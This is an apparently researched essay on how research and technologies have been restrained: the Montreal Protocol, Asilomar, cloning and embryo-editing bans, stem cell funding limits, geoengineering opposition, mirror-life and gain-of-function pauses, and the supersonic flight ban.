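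In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists firmly attributed this "ozone hole" to CFCs. The deal was in doubt until late in the talks. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled members of his administration to approve it. Britain, the main European opponent, had also just given up the presidency of the European Community, so countries that favoured limits led Europe's negotiators.

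The first targets were modest, requiring industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. The members agreed in London in 1990 to end both by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Within a decade of the signing, world production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

### Why countries joined

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply at a few factories instead of policing millions of refrigerators. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, which officials can calculate without knowing who used the chemicals.

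The harder problem was free-riding. A country that kept using CFCs would benefit from everybody else's restraint and pay nothing for it. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 how badly this can damage a treaty. In a simple model of the problem, each unit of pollution avoided is worth b to every country, and avoiding q units costs a country cq²/2. A country on its own avoids b/c units. If k countries form a treaty and consider their joint interest, each avoids kb/c. A member that leaves saves most of its costs and still enjoys most of the benefits. Working through the payoffs, it does better to stay only if:

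(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

So a treaty with more than three members cannot last, however many countries there are. In other versions of the model, large treaties can last, but only when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

In later work, Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol escaped this trap through its trade rules. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to them either. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They threatened to restrict imports of goods made using CFCs, such as electronics, but never did.

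The cost of staying out therefore rose as more countries joined. Suppose that complying costs a country 2 units more than it gains from its own cuts, and that losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 5. If members account for a share s of that trade, staying out costs 5s, so the country is better off joining once s is above 40%. The treaty also took effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not have to make cuts or give up trade while most of the market was still outside the treaty.

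Trade penalties often lack credibility because they also hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett argued that members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to impose them. Without restrictions, he reasoned, factories that used CFCs could move to non-member countries and export from there, so members would lose jobs and the environmental gain would be undone.

Taiwan's behaviour supports this argument. It could not join the treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it received no money under it. It phased out CFCs anyway, largely to protect its exports, since members could exempt a non-member from the trade restrictions if it met the targets. Trade rules were apparently not enough to persuade China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, through which richer countries pay for poorer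 ones to convert their factories.

The treaty also made it easy to tighten the rules later. Members can speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. Since 1990, such a vote has also needed a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The new schedule binds all members, even those who opposed it, without further ratification. In practice, members have always reached consensus, perhaps because those who might object know they could lose a vote. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

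### Patents and papers after 1987

The most promising replacements for CFCs in refrigeration were similar molecules with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does almost none. Chemists had known about such compounds for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in bulk, and redesign the equipment that would use them.

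To measure how much the treaty spurred this work, Dugoua counted patents and articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, twelve taken from a December 1988 scientific report and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name chemists use for these molecules (HCFC-22 alone has 40), and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

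The comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua left out three that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes and those with far higher counts. From the rest, she picked the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. The comparison stops in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles because new American rules on the air pollutants could have affected later research.

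The difference-in-differences estimate is that each substitute gained about 21 extra patents and 13 extra articles a year after the treaty, compared with earlier averages of 5.4 and 2.2. The effect first becomes clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, and both effects then grow. Dugoua's 2021 working paper gives the increases as 400% for patents and 500% for articles. Dugoua's June 2023 version, completed three days before the journal accepted the study, keeps both figures, though its detailed results put the rise in articles at 576%. The published article's abstract gives no percentages but draws the same conclusion.

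The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. About 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the larger estimates count a patent once for each substitute it lists. Dugoua therefore also counted each document once, compared the total with a synthetic control, and found 84 extra patents a year (a 135% rise) and 49 extra articles (177%). The larger estimates also leave out years in which nobody mentioned a given molecule. Including those years reduces the gains per substitute from 21 patents to about 17, and from 13 articles to about 8. For patents, the 135% rise is the safer figure to quote, and it is still more than a doubling.

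Parallel trends before 1987 are weak evidence for the first method, since Dugoua selected the comparison chemicals for having them. Dugoua ran a better check with the synthetic control, building it from only the first part of the period before the treaty, and it predicted the rest of that period well. The results also held when Dugoua gave more weight to often-cited patents and articles, or to those that mentioned a substitute many times. Companies could have biased the comparison by moving their chemists from air pollutants to CFC substitutes, but three-quarters of the organisations with patents on substitutes had never patented anything on the main comparison chemicals.

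### The claim that substitutes already existed

A common account gives the treaty much less credit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that the treaty was largely in the interest of American manufacturers, who had already begun to switch to safe alternatives. DuPont, the largest of them, made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States in 1986, but CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue. A company in that position could afford to stop selling CFCs, and might profit from a ban if it was ahead of its rivals in developing a more expensive replacement.

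Companies could make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less. They also already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale, and American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging foam in 1988. But a complete phase-out still required new compounds for refrigeration and air conditioning, which were growing markets.

If companies had been keeping finished substitutes secret, we would expect a rush of patent applications once the treaty was signed, as each company tried to file before its competitors. Dugoua found that monthly patenting climbed gradually, with no sudden jump. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did apply for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But they applied for most of their patents after 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done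 so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

DuPont's commercial interest also depended on regulation, because customers had little reason to pay several times as much for a coolant while they could still buy the cheap one. The company's position helps explain why the American government could support a treaty, but the prospect of legal limits made substitutes worth developing in the first place.

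Public alarm about the ozone hole is another possible cause. To test it, Dugoua identified six substitutes used only in industrial processes that shoppers would never see, such as precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but it does not separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science. The finding that CFCs had caused the hole came six months after the signing, and it could have led companies to expect stricter rules whatever consumers thought. Nearly all the rich countries ratified the treaty within the same nine months, so comparing them by ratification date cannot separate the two effects either. Dugoua's estimates are best read as the combined effect of the treaty, its first two amendments and the national laws that followed, at a time when the evidence of harm was getting stronger.

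The order of events suggests that the treaty's weak initial limits made stronger ones possible. In 1987 governments agreed to cuts that industry thought it could manage. Because those cuts were binding, companies invested in substitutes, and their progress lowered the expected cost of further cuts. Governments could then agree in 1990 and 1992 to a complete ban, which they had failed to negotiate in 1987. In the trade example above, if innovation halves the net cost of compliance from 2 units to 1, joining becomes worthwhile once members hold 20% of the market instead of 40%.

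The restriction on CFCs therefore worked partly by accelerating the development and deployment of substitutes. It did so without subsidies aimed at the new chemicals (Dugoua knew of no such programme), unlike the later push for solar and wind power. But chemists already knew which molecules to try, so a ban had less to accomplish here than it might elsewhere. The treaty's record is weak evidence that a ban would produce a substitute where nobody yet knows what one would look like. Patent counts also do not show how many years earlier the substitutes reached the market.

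### The CFC-11 breach

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The measurements implied that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time, so somebody was probably making it again.

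The pattern of concentrations suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used weather models to trace polluted air measured at stations in South Korea and Japan back to its source. They estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions. Too few stations covered the rest of the world to locate the source of the remainder.

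China's government responded with factory inspections and prosecutions. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the breach. Emissions from eastern China fell too.

Unlike nuclear inspectors, the scientists who detected the CFC-11 breach worked from outside the country's borders and learned no military secrets. But the breach went on for about six years before anyone reported it, and scientists could trace it only because they had stations downwind. Some regions are still poorly covered, and in November 2026 the treaty's members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations there, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because its measured concentrations do not match the emissions that countries report.

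### Ozone recovery and the next phase-out

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Since about 2000, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the UN in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, which assume that current policies continue. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

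A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress because the weather affects it so much. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades (WMO, 2026), but unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. A NASA scientist quoted by NOAA (2026) said the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

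The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

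The replacements also caused a new problem. HCFCs still damage ozone somewhat, so the treaty came to restrict them too, and many companies moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, the common coolant HFC-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFC-12, which HFC-134a often replaced, is several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate. But by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

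That year the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80% to 85%, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. As an amendment, the agreement binds only the countries that have ratified it, 175 of 198 so far. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

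Poorer countries still depend on the Multilateral Fund to make the change. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, nearly half of which was left over from earlier years. This is well below the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat called it adequate.

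## Stopping research by ethics rules and funding limits: cloning, embryo research and geoengineering

A biologist who wants to clone a person or edit an embryo needs no scarce material, and fertility clinics and university laboratories all over the world have the equipment. Governments therefore cannot prevent the work by guarding something like enriched uranium or a few chemical factories. But the biologist depends on other people. A funder has to pay for the work, an ethics board has to approve experiments on human subjects, and a journal has to publish the results before they do much for a career. A patent holder can refuse a licence, a government can close the clinic or prosecute, and colleagues can shun anyone who breaks the field's rules. This pressure works best on people who want an ordinary scientific career, and less well on a company with a rich backer, which has less to lose.

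### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). He feared that the tumour genes would get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment.

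Two years later other scientists gave *E. coli* new genes for antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Some scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

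About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most agreed to resume recombinant DNA research, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers before leaving. Some also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Legislation was hardly necessary, because the NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. The NIH relaxed the rules as the dangers turned out to be small.

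The halt lasted only about six months, but the guidelines delayed some experiments for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. Its rivals at Genentech, a Californian company, built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted less, and succeeded first. So the rules probably delayed particular teams by a year or two, and the field by much less.

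Asilomar is a poor test of whether scientists will permanently give up something they want. They had agreed only to a short pause, with a meeting already planned to end it, and they had a selfish reason to be careful. Berg later wrote that they had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as quoted in *Trust in Science*. The debate came anyway, and Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and recriminations after the meeting. Others had thought even modest precautions too expensive. At a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

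### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's udder cell. They had put the nuclei of such cells into 277 eggs to get one lamb. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries later banned the practice.

Nearly every government opposed cloning to produce a child, yet they failed to agree on a treaty against it. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to ban cloning embryos for research too, but Britain, Belgium and others refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that called on governments to prohibit all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The same disagreement over research kept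 the US Congress from passing a ban.

Scientists meanwhile got closer to being able to clone a person. A team in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 and took stem cells from them. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, the first primates made by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. Nobody has produced a verified cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed in 2002 to have done so but never offered evidence.

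Poor safety could explain most of this even without bans. The team cloned the two monkeys from the cells of a fetus, putting 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get them. When it used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced two live births, and both infants soon died. Copying a living person would require the second procedure, which no respectable clinic would attempt on women even if it were legal.

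Demand for human cloning was also weak. Fertility treatment and donated eggs or sperm already help most couples who want a child, and a clone of a dead child would be a new baby who looked the same. Some people do pay tens of thousands of dollars for cloned dogs, but that market is small. Researchers wanted cloned embryos mainly as a source of stem cells that matched a patient. In 2006 and 2007, Japanese and American scientists learned to make similar cells from ordinary skin cells, and most laboratories switched to those.

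No cloned children have appeared in the countries and American states that never banned human cloning, which suggests that laws were not the main obstacle. This evidence is imperfect, because a doctor in such a place would still face the contempt of colleagues elsewhere, and bans in other places may have kept the procedure dangerous by preventing doctors from practising it. But nobody had cloned even a monkey this way until 2018, so the laws probably caused little delay before then. Their effect since is unknown.

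### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes is easier than cloning. CRISPR, a technique from 2012, lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen point and change it. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had forged the ethics approval, and several foreign scientists who knew about the plan had not reported it. His university dismissed him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. A third edited child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that had already begun. No other such births are publicly known, so the penalties may have deterred imitators, although other scientists also had good medical reasons to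 hold back.

CRISPR often changes some of an embryo's cells but not others, a condition known as mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot know whether the rest are sound. Parents also seldom need the procedure, because they can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one. The exception is when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples in this position. A 2020 report by scientific academies estimated that no more than 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that there might be thousands of such couples affected by sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

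A moratorium on medical use does little harm because few patients lose anything by waiting. But some people want embryo editing for enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry told the audience that embryo editing offered no real benefit against disease and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Geneticists doubt that editing could produce them, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. Still, if parents came to believe it could, the ban would come under much more pressure.

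In the United States, the ban is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and nobody can legally run such a trial without the FDA. The ban ends if Congress fails to renew it even once. Patents are another barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses newer and more precise editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes, but it lets universities and other non-profit bodies use the tools in their own research without a written licence.

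In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy companies and scientists called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on editing the human germline. One of their representatives, Bruce Levine, said that scientists did not have the tools to make it safe and would not have them for at least ten years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also lists ways to enforce the moratorium: stronger laws, no grants or academic rewards for people who ignore it, and limits on their access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. The organisations also have an interest in a moratorium, since a scandal over edited babies could damage their own treatments, which change only a patient's non-reproductive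 cells.

Companies were already planning to make gene-edited babies. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched a company that NPR (2025) described as the first to announce that it would try. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under ethics review. A rival, Preventive, has money from Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, so it does not depend on the funders that the moratorium's sponsors hoped to enlist.

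The science has also advanced, and by June 2026 researchers had used a newer method, base editing, on human embryos, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which leaves less room for error. Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's Megan Allyse discusses ethics of embryo-editing research* (2026) reports that Allyse, a bioethicist, questioned how the study had got through the several layers of ethical review that such work normally faces.

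The US ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was still in force in September 2026, and Origin was still testing its technology on cells, according to Stein (2026), *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. The companies have discussed several ways around the law. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports that Undark cites. Tie has pointed to state laws that let patients try unapproved treatments, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a post by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. Berry thought that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The moratorium's sponsors think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both could be right, since a clinic can start a pregnancy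 without understanding the risks to the child.

The scientific consensus against editing embryos may also be weaker than it looks. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2026, a journalist said he or she had begun hearing from researchers who privately favour it but are mostly too timid to say so because of what happened to He Jiankui. Fear for their reputations can hold researchers back for years, but it also hides how many would start work if the rules changed.

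### The American limit on stem cell funding

The American limits on funding for human embryonic stem cell research are one of the few cases here in which a restriction's effects can be measured. These cells can grow into any tissue in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying early embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells but not for making or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

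Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields grew rapidly from 1998 after American breakthroughs, and scientists could not easily move from one to the other. The researchers took 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the papers citing them each year. To allow for the general decline in America's share of world science, they tested whether American follow-up work had fallen further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference.

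American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Bush's announcement cannot explain all of the fall in 2001, since papers take months to write and publish. Furman and colleagues attribute the early part of the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze applications for stem cell grants.

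Together, these shortfalls equal nearly three years of expected American output. Americans wrote about a third of the field's papers, so the world lost roughly one year's worth of work over seven years. The true loss was probably smaller, because some foreign laboratories expanded to fill the gap.

The elite universities that led the recovery could find other money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Institutions outside the country's top 25 universities recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell behind only in 2001. State governments also promised large sums but paid out little before the recovery began.

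In a second study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found no significant effect on the American total. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared where the papers' authors worked with where scientists in neighbouring fields worked.

| Share of the world's papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
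|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results are compatible. Scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after 1998, so even a deep early loss hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also saw American work lag at first. Their comparison with other stem cells is weakened because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could move into that field, a problem Furman and colleagues had tried to avoid. The result for RNA interference avoids this problem and also shows no lasting American deficit.

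The location of the work changed more. California and Massachusetts, which funded the research themselves, came to produce 42% of American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. American stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in neighbouring fields. Making new cell lines, the one activity the policy had targeted, declined by only about 6% relative to other American work.

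The effect was much larger in Germany, Italy and the other restrictive countries. Many of them made the research illegal instead of only refusing to fund it, and their share of the field was less than half their share of neighbouring fields. Public opinion in those countries probably discouraged scientists as well, so the laws may not have caused all of the effect. Scientists in Britain, Israel, Singapore and other permissive countries did much of the work that scientists in the restrictive countries did not do.

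### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with fine particles in the stratosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed it in 1974. For three decades most climate scientists avoided the subject, fearing that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with an essay in 2006. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and attributes its absence to opposition to the experiments that would be needed first.

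Computer modelling grew quickly after 2006, but outdoor experiments did not. The best-known attempt was SCoPEx, a Harvard project to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended a delay until the team had consulted the public. The flight never happened, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

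Opponents objected to what the experiment might lead to, though nobody seriously argued that two kilograms of dust would hurt anyone. No safety precaution could address that objection. Local opposition also stopped a test in California in 2024, when Alameda's city council refused to let the University of Washington keep spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a moored aircraft carrier.

Other groups have gone ahead with less consultation. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban after learning of launches on its territory. Stardust, a company with American and Israeli roots, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and a way to spread them. The same year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor tests,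 while Florida made it a crime to release substances in order to change the weather or the climate. Universities had the most to lose from public criticism, so it put the most pressure on the researchers who were most likely to consult the public and publish their results.

Opposition has probably delayed outdoor research by several years. Whether it has delayed the use of geoengineering is harder to judge, because no government is known to have decided to use it, and a government might have hesitated anyway for fear of its neighbours' reaction.

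### Mirror life and dangerous viruses

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one. Their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

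Thirty-eight scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science* in December 2024 and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They judged that nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. They asked scientists not to try to make one and funders not to pay for such work. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and had stopped.

They acted much earlier than Berg's group, which called for a pause after scientists had moved genes between species. Few careers or companies depend on the work at this stage, so few people would lose much by holding back. The disagreements are about the intermediate steps. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make them easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer. It is too early to tell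 whether the warning has delayed anything, because a mirror cell would not exist yet even without it.

In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics call this gain-of-function research, because it gives a virus a new ability, and they fear a laboratory accident. Supporters argue that it helps health agencies recognise a coming pandemic. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods. It then reversed its advice, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by a majority for the Dutch one, and both appeared in 2012. Flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

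In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the agency lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals case by case.

The pause was harder to define than the stem cell rules because officials had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, while anyone can check when a scientist created a cell line. During the pause, the NIH decided that it did not cover a grant that helped pay for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, a decision critics still dispute. In May 2025 President Trump stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries and suspended it in the United States. He gave officials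 120 days to write a new policy defining which experiments count, but they missed the deadline.

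## Regulation and cost in supersonic flight and nuclear power

Governments restricted supersonic airliners and nuclear power stations after engineers had built them. Both were also expensive, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed to their decline. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since restrictions and high costs both limit how many are built, and building fewer gives manufacturers less chance to learn how to cut costs.

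### Concorde and the sonic boom

The British and French governments agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, at an estimated cost of about £150 million. The agreement had no exit clause, so neither could easily leave as the bill grew to more than £1 billion, most of which taxpayers never recovered. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, but only 14 went into airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France.

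Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. It flew from New York to London in three and a half hours, half the usual time, but used three to four times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. Flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag. At cruising speed Concorde got about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, while a 747 got about 17.

President Kennedy announced an American rival to Concorde in 1963. Boeing's design would have been larger and faster, and the federal government would have paid most of the development cost. But in March 1971 both houses of Congress refused to keep funding it, the Senate by 51 votes to 46, and Boeing never finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the subsidy and the noise, and some scientists feared that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer.

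The noise problem was worst over land. A supersonic aircraft's shock waves merge before they reach the ground, producing a sonic boom that sounds like a clap of thunder all along the route. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1967 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded a national campaign against the boom. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, attributes it to the public backlash against such tests.

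The 1973 rule limited speed instead of noise because researchers did not yet know how loud a boom people would accept. The rule therefore applied to an aircraft with no audible boom just as it did to Concorde. A manufacturer could get special permission for test flights, but had no assurance that airlines would ever be able to use the aircraft. The ban therefore gave manufacturers little incentive to reduce the boom, unlike the limits on CFCs, which encouraged chemical companies to find a substitute.

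### Would Concorde have failed anyway?

The case against the ban is that it shrank Concorde's market. Concorde could not cross the Pacific without refuelling, so without routes across America it had few outside the North Atlantic. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but hardly any went on to buy. If the manufacturers had built 160 aircraft instead of 20, and costs had fallen by 20% with each doubling, the last would have cost about half as much to build as the twentieth. The manufacturers had also planned a version with quieter engines and a longer range, but dropped it for lack of orders.

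The timing does not fit this account well. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders mattered most, gave up their options in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued the ban. The oil crisis cannot explain their decision either, since it began that October. The airlines may have been anticipating the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970, but they also had good reason to worry about how much fuel the aircraft used per passenger.

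The Atlantic flights are better evidence, because Concorde could fly at full speed most of the way. Seats cost several times as much as an ordinary first-class ticket, and most flights were half-empty, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). British Airways eventually made an operating profit on the service, but only after the government had paid for the aircraft. The airlines retired Concorde in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

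The Soviet Union had its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, and its government could permit flights over land and set the price of fuel. The Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights across the country over about seven months in 1977 and 1978 before the service ended. The aircraft was so unreliable that its failure is weak evidence of how a better one would have done.

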